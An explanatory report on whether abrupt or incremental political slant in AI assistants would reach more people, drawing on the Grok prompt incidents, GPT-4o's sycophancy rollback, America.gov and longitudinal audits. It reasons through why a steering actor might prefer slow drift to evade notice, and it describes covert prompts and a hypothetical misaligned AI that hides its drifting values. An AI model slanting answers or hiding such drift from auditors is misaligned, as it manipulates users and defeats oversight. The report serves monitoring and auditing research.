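# Sudden or Gradual Slant in AI Assistants: Which Could Steer More People?

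## What is slant in an AI assistant, and why would its speed matter?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are among the best known. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a large body of text how to continue text it receives. People ask these assistants about recipes and spreadsheets, and also about subjects on which the public often disagrees, such as rents, immigration and elections.

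Slant is a consistent tilt in an assistant's answers toward one side of such a contested question. It may appear in an answer's claims, emphasis, omissions or tone, or in a refusal to answer.

A model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance. A prompt could presumably add slant as well as reduce it. Anyone who wanted to slant an assistant deliberately would have to decide how quickly to do it.

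### Five kinds of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a usable breakdown of slant by distinguishing five kinds of bias in the answers of large language models (LLMs). User invalidation is language that dismisses the user's viewpoint beyond any factual disagreement, for instance by putting the user's own phrase in scare quotes. User escalation is language that adopts and amplifies the question's political stance. In personal political expression, the model presents a political opinion as its own. Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one perspective or leaving others out when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side only. Political refusal means declining to engage with a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

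Suppose, to take an invented case, that a user asks whether her city should cap rent increases. A neutral answer might read:

> Supporters say a cap protects tenants from sudden increases and lets families stay near work and school. Critics say it discourages building and upkeep, leaving fewer flats available. Much depends on how high the cap is and whether new buildings are exempt.

With a mild tilt against the cap, it might read:

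> A rent cap would give some tenants relief from sudden increases. But critics point out that it discourages building and upkeep, so people looking for a flat find fewer, and that landlords may sell up. Much depends on whether the city can do without that housing.

The second answer is polite, and each of its points is one that people make in real debates about rent. But it tilts against rent caps by giving supporters one short sentence and critics several objections, and by taking the loss of housing for granted in its closing line. This is asymmetric coverage, and it is much harder to spot than an open statement such as "I think rent caps are a mistake". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the most advanced models have significant political biases of this sort, and that these are hard to detect in any single conversation.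 For example, a model might use rhetoric that favours one side while appearing neutral, or give helpful answers for only one political angle.

OpenAI's own test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five phrasings each. The phrasings range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Where bias appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. From a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few questions are politically slanted.

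These are a company's measurements of its own product, with its own model as the grader. The score also measures only the amount of bias in each answer, whereas slant requires answers to lean consistently in the same direction.

### How a release reaches users

A release is any change that alters what users receive. The assistant runs on the provider's computers, so a change takes effect as soon as the provider switches it on for users, without their installing anything. The provider can make such a change in four places.

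Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. New weights mean a new or retrained model.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) treat it as the low-effort way to steer a model, because a provider can rewrite it without costly retraining and even small changes can alter the tone and substance of answers. For one experiment, they wrote system prompts that gave a model a belief in a political conspiracy theory. A sample prompt also includes the line "Your values subtly guide your responses, without explicit mention."

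Routing is the automatic choice of which model answers a message. OpenAI explained in its *Model Release Notes* in October 2025 that its router was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to particular models. A provider could route political questions in the same way.

Retrieval is the search for web pages or documents on which the assistant bases its answer. A different choice of sources can tilt the answer even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test because, it said, separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. A tilt in those systems would therefore not affect the published scores.

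The audience for such changes is very large. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and more than 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google counted a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta counted more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's Polish news report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives these two figures and warns that weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI claimed six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app.

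With an audience of this size, even a mild tilt could matter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses real social networks to simulate what happens when some users let a language model edit their posts. The edits made posts about abortion more favourable to abortion, and the more people used the model, the further the network's average opinion moved in that direction. This supports the general point about scale but doesn't provide an estimate for ChatGPT, because the users are simulated and the model edits their messages to each other instead of answering their questions.

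OpenAI made at least ten changes to everyday chat in ChatGPT between 22 January and 7 October 2026, about one every four weeks. The dates below come from the model notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and, for 5 May, ChatAI's *OpenAI Replaces ChatGPT's Default Model With GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 January | New system prompt for the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant |
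| 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant: more measured tone, clearer advice |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teaser-style phrases |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default for all users |
| 28 May | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant: easier to read, fewer bullet points |
| 24 June | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant: advice, planning and shopping |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default on the Free and Go plans that week; Plus and Pro subscribers get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol |
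| 14 September | Automatic switching from Instant to Thinking ends for Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 7 October | GPT-6 for paying users, with the Free and Go plans from the next day |

OpenAI presents these changes as matters of style, accuracy, relevance or convenience, and nothing in its announcements suggests a political purpose. But such changes can still affect the parts of an answer where slant would appear. The February update, for instance, was meant to make the model put the most important information first more reliably, and on a contested question, deciding what is most important is a judgement about emphasis. Users also have limited time to compare the old model with the new one, because OpenAI generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor.

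### Who might tilt the answers

A steering actor is whoever tilts an assistant's answers on purpose. The assistant's owner can have it changed. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes New York Times tests in which updates by Musk's company xAI had, by July 2025, moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though to the left on about a third. An insider, such as an employee with access to the system prompt, could make a change the company never approved. A government could compel or press a provider to favour the official position. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could tilt the answers of later models if developers let it help build them.

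### Abrupt and incremental slant

An actor can introduce all of a chosen tilt in one release (abrupt slant) or add it in small steps over many releases (incremental slant). Drift is a wider term for any cumulative change in one direction over many releases, whether or not anyone intends it.

Incremental slant builds in steps, as new versions of an assistant are released. Between releases, the assistant's answers hold steady apart from random variation, as long as the sources it retrieves stay the same. *Changing Tunes*, a 36-week study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found small political shifts that often coincided with new versions.

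Some simple arithmetic explains why an actor would care about speed. Take a tilt of size *T* and ten releases at equal intervals. If the actor introduces the whole tilt in the first release and nobody intervenes, users receive answers with tilt *T* during all ten intervals, which makes 10*T* in total. If the actor adds a tenth of the tilt with each release, the total is

(*T*/10) × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5.5*T*.

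Without any intervention, then, the slow version delivers 45 per cent less exposure than the abrupt one. But if the provider withdraws the abrupt version after one interval, users have received only *T*, less than a fifth of what the undisturbed slow version delivers. On these assumptions, an abrupt slant has to last more than five and a half intervals, or about five months at ChatGPT's recent pace, to deliver more exposure than a slow one. The calculation assumes that the slow version runs its full course, and it doesn't cover how exposure changes opinions.

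### The argument for slow drift as the greater danger

The case for worrying more about drift than about sudden slant has five premises.

1. People notice a sudden change in an assistant's answers fast.
2. Once people have noticed a slant, the provider reverses it, typically by a rollback, in which it withdraws the release and restores the earlier version.
3. The steering actor foresees this.
4. A slow drift escapes notice, because no single step is large enough to attract attention.
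5. A slow drift moves opinion as much as a sudden slant of the same final size.

If abrupt slant is noticed quickly and can be reliably reversed, the provider will remove it before it has influenced many people. Together with the other premises, this implies that a patient actor will choose gradual drift, and that drift is therefore the greater danger.

A sudden change can be reversed quickly. OpenAI's records show that in June 2025 it rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Much of the argument's plausibility comes from the better-known troubles of GPT-4o and Grok in 2025. But a sudden change can also last for weeks. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting of GPT-5.2, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, and didn't restore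 it until 4 February. Neither the o4-mini change nor the GPT-5.2 change involved politics.

The first conclusion can also hold without the second. If auditors catch drift as reliably as users catch sudden changes, abrupt slant still limits itself, but drift is no longer the greater danger. The second conclusion also assumes that the actor keeps control of the assistant for as many releases as the plan requires, which is not among the five premises.

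Several authors have made parts of this argument. Kröger and Barkett accept that users could probably recognise drastic changes on their own, but argue that subtle shifts in framing or emphasis may go unnoticed and still affect people's opinions. They use this point to justify automated monitoring and make no claim about which kind of change someone trying to steer opinion would prefer.

For a misaligned AI, the closest text to this argument is a fictional scenario that Westover and Khandelwal co-wrote on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An AI system named Agent-0 has a long-term memory, which causes its values to change over the months. At first the changes are obvious, and developers quickly patch them with further training. As Agent-0 becomes more intelligent and strategic, the drift becomes harder to see. As in the argument, obvious changes are noticed and fixed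 quickly, while later drift stays hidden. But here the system's values drift, and the drift stays hidden because the agents keep their new values secret, not because it happens in small steps.

*Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics* (2025), a preprint on the mathematical modelling of thought, predicts more generally that AI manipulation is more likely to take subtle forms, including gradual shifts in beliefs, than extreme ones. This is an untested remark made in passing, and it concerns the audience's beliefs, which might shift gradually even if the assistant's slant appeared all at once.

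None of these works contains all five premises of the argument, and in each of them the danger comes from subtlety or secrecy at least as much as from slowness. A sudden slant can still be hard to notice. For example, a provider could install Kröger and Barkett's conspiracy prompt, which instructs the model to hide the belief, in a single release.

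## How quickly are sudden changes noticed and reversed?

The argument that slow drift could steer more people begins with the claims that people notice sudden changes quickly and that the provider then reverses them. Four cases from 2025 seem to support both claims. Three involve Grok, which replies publicly on Elon Musk's social network X when users tag it in a post. The fourth involves GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI was then running in ChatGPT.

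Czopek (2025) traced the Grok incidents for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces the xAI statement that gives the exact time of the May change. The GPT-4o dates are OpenAI's own, from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Case | Time of the change | First public notice | Fix | Who noticed | What gave it away |
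|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Unknown | By 23 February | By 23 February | X users | Grok repeated the hidden instruction when users asked for its reasoning |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 24–25 April | No date given; clear to OpenAI by 27 April | New system prompt late on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Users and OpenAI staff | Flattery and approval in ordinary conversations |
| Grok, May 2025 | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | 14 May | Within hours | X users | Replies about South Africa to questions on baseball and television |
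| Grok, July 2025 | 6 or 7 July | 7 July, in a press report on the new prompt | Evening of 8 July, in part | Journalists and X users | Partisan answers, then praise for Hitler |

### What gave the Grok changes away

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had joined from OpenAI. He wrote that Musk was not involved and that the company had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out.

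That is a fast response to a complaint, but it doesn't show how long the instruction had been there. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief, but neither account gives a starting time. Users found the instruction in the visible reasoning. Without that, they would have seen only an answer with two names missing, which is hard to notice unless one already expects the names.

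In the May case, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X early on 14 May, which made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about a pitcher's salary, the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max or cuts to Medicaid then received remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI did not explain what had happened until late the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

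Platformer attributed the failure to replies so far off topic that they all but guaranteed the project would backfire. It expected later interventions to be more subtle and more relevant. An instruction that took effect only when users asked about South Africa would presumably have lasted longer, even though it would have been just as sudden.

Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok significantly. New lines in the published system prompt then told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Liberal.gr's *Εν μέσω της κόντρας Μασκ*, a Greek report based on The Verge, dates these lines to Sunday 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, relies on a programmer who dates the change to Monday 7 July. The Greek report adds that Grok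 had been giving provocative answers since the Friday announcement, including antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood.

By the morning of Tuesday 8 July, users were complaining of that tilt. One said that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. People therefore noticed a political shift within days, before the worst posts became the main news. They had unusual help, because the owner had told them to expect a difference and the new instructions were public.

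xAI acted instead on posts Grok made on 8 July. In them, Grok made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". By about 7 p.m. Eastern time, a post from Grok's account said that xAI was working to remove the posts and had acted to block hate speech. xAI also took the bot offline for a time.

xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction only temporarily. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, the company told Grok on 11 July to distrust mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The New York Times tests found that the answers had moved further to the right by 11 July. The tilt that users had first complained about therefore outlasted the scandal,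 which ended in a day or so.

xAI disowned the changes of February and May, blaming the first on an employee and calling the second unauthorised without naming anyone. In July its owner wanted Grok's answers to move, having complained that it was "parroting legacy media". The claim that providers reverse a slant once people notice it seems to hold when the provider regards the slant as a mistake or an embarrassment. It is much weaker when the provider chose it.

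### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy differs from political slant because it favours whichever side the user is on, rather than the same side with everybody. The episode is still useful here because OpenAI described how it withdrew the update and why its tests had failed to stop it.

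The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, from the first affected users to the restored model.

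Nearly all of OpenAI's evidence before the release was favourable. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, where OpenAI runs it on prepared sets of questions, and in A/B tests, where OpenAI gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before deployment didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

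The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then merges them into one model. One change in this update turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

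OpenAI's response in April shows that a provider can act within hours once it wants to, first through the system prompt and then by restoring the old model. But the episode also shows that checking each component separately can miss their combined effect. Users received all the components at once in April, and the effect was obvious. If OpenAI had released them one by one over several months, each might still have passed its check, and it's unclear at what point users would have objected.

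The speed of this discovery is weaker evidence about how quickly people would notice a political slant. Flattery can appear in any conversation, including ones about a user's own plans and feelings, where people can judge for themselves that the praise is excessive. A slant on rent control reaches only users who ask about housing, and some of them will share the assistant's view and see nothing wrong. Even with flattery, the small group in the A/B test liked the new model, and the problem became clear only after the model was released to everyone.

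OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to tell users about subtle updates too. Such notices help people look for a difference, but they can cover only changes the provider knows about and is willing to disclose.

### Cases since July 2025

Later cases fit the pattern of quick discovery and quick reversal less well. In early 2026, xAI began rolling out a test version of Grok 4.20 and advertised its political answers as a selling point. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reports that Musk posted screenshots in which Grok answered a flat "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude said yes. The screenshots compare Grok with its rivals, so they don't establish how far its answers had moved from the previous version, but they do show a provider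 presenting a tilt as an improvement. Users hardly need to detect a tilt that is advertised, and the provider has little reason to withdraw it.

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a government website with a chatbot built on technology from Gemini and Grok. The chatbot first answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which Trump disputes. It began refusing the question while Trump was still speaking at the launch, according to Associated Press reporting relayed by TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*. It also began declining questions about whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

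People noticed within a day, helped by how sudden the change was. Senator Adam Schiff and other Democrats had already shared screenshots of the chatbot's first answers, which happened to record how it behaved before the change. *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic, compared several answers from Tuesday with refusals from Wednesday. For example, on Tuesday the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance under Trump's budget law, but on Wednesday it declined to give estimates of that kind.

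The change was uneven. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users still got answers while others got refusals. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, found the chatbot still contradicting Trump on inflation on 30 September, although The New Republic relayed a refusal on the same subject. The cause is uncertain. The headline of Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) attributes the change to the White House, but AFP considered it unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that the site would continue to receive updates. None of these reports mentions a reversal.

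Refusing to answer counts as slant only if the refusals favour one side. Several of the reported refusals do, because they withhold official facts that contradict the president or reflect badly on him. If the administration did order these refusals, America.gov is an example of a sudden change that people noticed almost at once but that publicity did not undo.

Around the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, most public complaints were about problems other than sudden changes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study of seven chatbot services in which 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that when researchers pressed two models to name a candidate, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers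 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. This is a standing difference between products and does not show whether either had changed suddenly.

A repeated audit found one abrupt change. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent the same set of political questions through the users' own accounts. The first round covered 160 users in the four days up to the vote (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The second covered 167 users from 11 to 14 November (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026).

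Before the vote, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Afterwards it named a better match in 34 of 616, or 5.5 per cent, and most of these answers favoured Democrats. The share of answers to such requests that cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from 78 per cent to zero. But ChatGPT's answers to a set of repeated news questions had almost exactly the same slant before and after the vote, so its political slant had not shifted in general.

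The auditors could not establish the cause. They had changed their questions to the past tense for the second round, asking whom a user *should have* voted for, and the new wording may not have triggered a rule about upcoming elections. OpenAI may also have switched off a safeguard after the vote. The findings are preliminary, and two AI models rated the answers for slant. The change was noticed because the auditors had asked before the vote, kept the answers and asked again eight days after it.

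### Sudden changes that only stored answers revealed

Studies that question assistants every day can find changes that cause no scandal. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models a fixed set of questions almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the election, and asked each in 22 forms, for a total of more than 12,000. They used an application programming interface (API), which lets software query the models, rather than the chat apps that most people use.

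To follow so many answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Here each list had 384 numbers. For every model and question, they calculated the average embedding over the whole period and then measured how far each day's answer lay from it. They used the cosine distance between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A graph of the distance stays roughly level while a model's behaviour is steady, but jumps to a new level and stays there if the behaviour changes permanently.

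Cen and colleagues found three sudden changes in models' answers. The change on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with the switch from its May version to its August version. Another, on 3 September, appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent in predictions and exit-poll questions but absent from some other subjects. The researchers had no clear explanation for this change or for the third, on 24 September. These models had no internet access, so the day's news could not have changed their answers directly.

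The wording changed only slightly. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted how voters would view Kamala Harris and said the numbers reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, it referred to the challenges she faced in public perception. Only readers who had seen the earlier answer could notice such a change, and few of them would.

The unexplained steps are good evidence that sudden shifts can go unremarked, but weaker evidence that a provider caused them. Models from two rival companies shifted on the same day, so the cause may have been on the researchers' side. The study switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September and could have changed its own software at the same time. A later step in GPT-4o with web search coincided with a rise in answers that broke off before the end. Cosine distance also registers any change in an answer's content or phrasing and doesn't measure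 political direction.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used the ordinary chat interfaces, which brought it closer to what users see. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. Each run used a fresh temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not influence it.

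The chatbots rated the long-term effect on the United States of 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations, from −5 to +5. They also rated the benefit of 15 imaginary reforms from 1 to 5. With each rating they gave their confidence, also from 1 to 5, and a short comment. Vasilyev identified three changes in the services from the 16,500 judgments they made that month. In the table, the size of a score is its distance from zero.

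| Service | Dates in 2026 | Visible sign | Change in the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | None, unless a user asked for the model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training information ends | Average rating of reforms 3.41 instead of 3.67; comments 16 per cent longer |
| Mistral's Vibe | 27 September to the end of the study | A renamed option, and a missing one the next day | Average size of scores for presidential actions down from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence in them down from 4.05 to 2.92 |
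| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | None | Average size of scores for presidential actions about 2.0 instead of 2.8 or 2.9; many more scores of zero |

Vasilyev noticed Sonnet's change because he also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff. Sonnet usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were longer and it rated the reforms as less contested, though its scores for presidential actions moved little. When it went back to January for one day in the middle, the comments and ratings went back too. Vasilyev concluded that Anthropic had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

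Mistral's change was the largest and lasted longest. The company was moving accounts to a new version of its service, and Vasilyev's account moved on 27 September. The comments became three to four times as long, and the judgments became milder. Someone who used the chatbot regularly might have noticed the length. The drop in scores was harder to notice because it averaged about 0.7 points, and two runs on the same day before the switch had differed by 0.66. Asking one question before the switch and one after it would not have been enough to distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

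Opus 5 is the most instructive of the three cases because only its judgments revealed the change. On the unusual days, the share of zero scores was 8 per cent at high effort and 14 per cent at maximum effort, compared with 2.5 per cent or less at other times. Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became about twice as common. The model's reported knowledge cutoff stayed the same, and the system prompt that Anthropic publishes had not changed since July. In the Grok case of July 2025, the published prompt had led people directly to the cause, but here it would not have helped them. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev does not know what caused it.

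Picking out odd days after seeing the data can make chance look like a pattern, so Vasilyev also compared all the days before Opus 5.5's release with all the days from the release onward. This split doesn't depend on which days looked odd. Of the 12 measures, 11 still differed by more than chance would readily explain.

None of the three changes was clearly partisan. On the unusual days, Opus 5's scores moved toward zero for all four administrations. The chatbots normally rated the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations as beneficial on average and those of both Trump administrations as harmful, so this shift narrowed the gap between the parties. Anthropic may not have intended this effect, but a change can evidently alter how an assistant judges four presidencies without giving users any sign of it.

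### Why the known cases are a poor guide

In the cases recorded here, people noticed conspicuous changes within hours or days but found the quiet sudden ones only in stored answers, so sudden changes are not always noticed quickly. Users can recognise irrelevant replies, praise for Hitler and constant flattery without comparing answers over time. These changes would have been just as easy to recognise if they had appeared gradually, at least once they were strong enough. America.gov is the main case in which suddenness itself helped people notice the change, and even there they needed screenshots from the first day.

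In the earlier calculation, a sudden slant had to last about five months to produce more exposure than a slow one. GPT-4o's flattery lasted about five days, and the "white genocide" replies lasted less than a day. Mistral's milder judgments were still in place after 16 days, when Vasilyev stopped asking, and nothing suggests that the company had any reason to withdraw them.

The four cases of 2025 are also not a fair sample of sudden changes, because any list of incidents leaves out the changes that nobody caught. Suppose, for illustration, that providers make 100 sudden changes to political answers in a year. Ten are obvious, and users catch each of them within two days. The other 90 are subtle, and nobody notices them. A list of known incidents would then contain only the ten changes that users caught within two days, and a reader could easily conclude that sudden slant never lasts, even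 though users missed 90 of the 100 changes.

The list also overrepresents quick discoveries among the changes that people eventually find. A change made in September 2026 can appear on a list drawn up at the end of November only if someone noticed it in under three months. If discovery takes two years, the change will be missing until 2028. Because of this effect, which statisticians call right truncation, the recorded delays for recent changes are all short, however long the typical delay really is.

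Asking chatbots the same questions on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody complains about. Vasilyev found three changes in a single month at two of the three providers studied. That is a high rate compared with the few public scandals of the past two years, although the changes were much milder. Vasilyev identified the changes afterwards, from the data and the chatbots' answers about themselves, and warns that smaller ones may have gone unnoticed. The method would also have missed a slant on any subject outside the 55 items.

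Neither Cen and colleagues nor Vasilyev found a clear case of someone quietly introducing a partisan slant on purpose. This may be because nobody tried, or because someone did it on questions they didn't ask.

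## Have assistants' political answers drifted over successive releases?

Assistants' political answers change from one release to the next, but most of the measured changes are small, and studies of the same ChatGPT models disagree about whether the answers moved left or right. The main exception is Grok, whose answers shifted a long way within weeks, after its owner publicly complained about them.

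### Small shifts in a disputed direction

For *Changing Tunes*, Bruno Nogueira and colleagues drew 200 questions on 12 political topics from real changes in regulation and put them to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved increasingly to the right over time. The paper describes the movement as small overall, though more pronounced for some topics and models. The shifts often coincided with new versions. The models also became less certain and hedged more.

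The hedging makes the rightward movement harder to interpret. If a model's answers start slightly left of centre and a new version adds "experts disagree" to most of them, they will score closer to the centre. That counts as a move to the right, even though the new version makes no new right-wing claims. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Claude Opus 5's judgments of four presidencies became more neutral for a few days and the gap between the parties narrowed.

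The number of releases also matters more than the number of weeks. If a provider releases a new version every two months, its answers have only four or five chances to shift in 36 weeks. Weekly testing makes each shift easier to measure, but it can't show whether the next ten releases would continue in the same direction.

Earlier work on ChatGPT also found a move to the right. Liu and colleagues (2025), at Peking University and Renmin University, gave versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores respondents from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. ZME Science reports that they ran more than 3,000 tests and that the versions compared included ones from June and November 2023. The newer versions were further right on both economic and social issues, by more than chance would explain, but remained left of centre. According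 to Gizmodo, the researchers thought the shift more likely had technical causes than political ones. OpenAI has long since replaced these models, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, extended the comparison to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They requested each model by a dated identifier so that OpenAI could not change the version during the study. They also varied the prompt wording. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still reproduced progressive personality profiles.

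In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) reached nearly the opposite result with three of the same models. They used the Political Compass test in English and Spanish and repeated it three times for each set of conditions. In the table, zero is the centre, and negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
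|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

In English, GPT-4o was to the right of GPT-3.5 on economics, but GPT-5.2 was well to the left of both. In Spanish, each newer model was further left. Switching GPT-3.5 from English to Spanish moved it by about 1.05 points on the economic axis, slightly more than the 0.90 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English. Auditors who each tested in a different language could therefore report different trends for the same three models.

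The averages also combine six roles that the researchers gave each model. One was neutral, and the others represented Argentine political traditions, from the Peronist left to the libertarian right. If GPT-5.2 is better at playing a left-wing Peronist, its average will move left even if its answers to ordinary users don't. This may explain part of the disagreement with Aksoy and colleagues. Neither study shows how the ChatGPT product has changed, since its answers also depend on the system prompt, routing and retrieval.

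Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* examined whether chatbots' political answers had shifted in response to the change of government in Washington. In 2025, seven chatbots took the Political Compass test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. They answered each question three times in new chats, and their most frequent answer counted. Compared with tests David Rozado published in 2024, the results showed no evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama had become meaningfully more conservative. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, although the Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

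This result doesn't contradict *Changing Tunes*, because a short quiz with three repetitions could easily miss a small shift. It can also miss a large change in how often a model refuses to answer, because a refusal has no position on a left–right scale. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and users who asked for an opinion would have noticed the difference.

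### How a jump can look like a slope

A rising curve does not prove that a model changed gradually. In his 30-day study of five chatbot configurations, Vasilyev also compared the scores from days further and further apart. For a gap of *d* days, he calculated

*D*(*d*) = average of |score on day *t* + *d* − score on day *t*|

over all the items and all the pairs of days separated by that gap. If a chatbot's judgments vary only at random, *D* stays level as the gap grows. If they drift, it rises.

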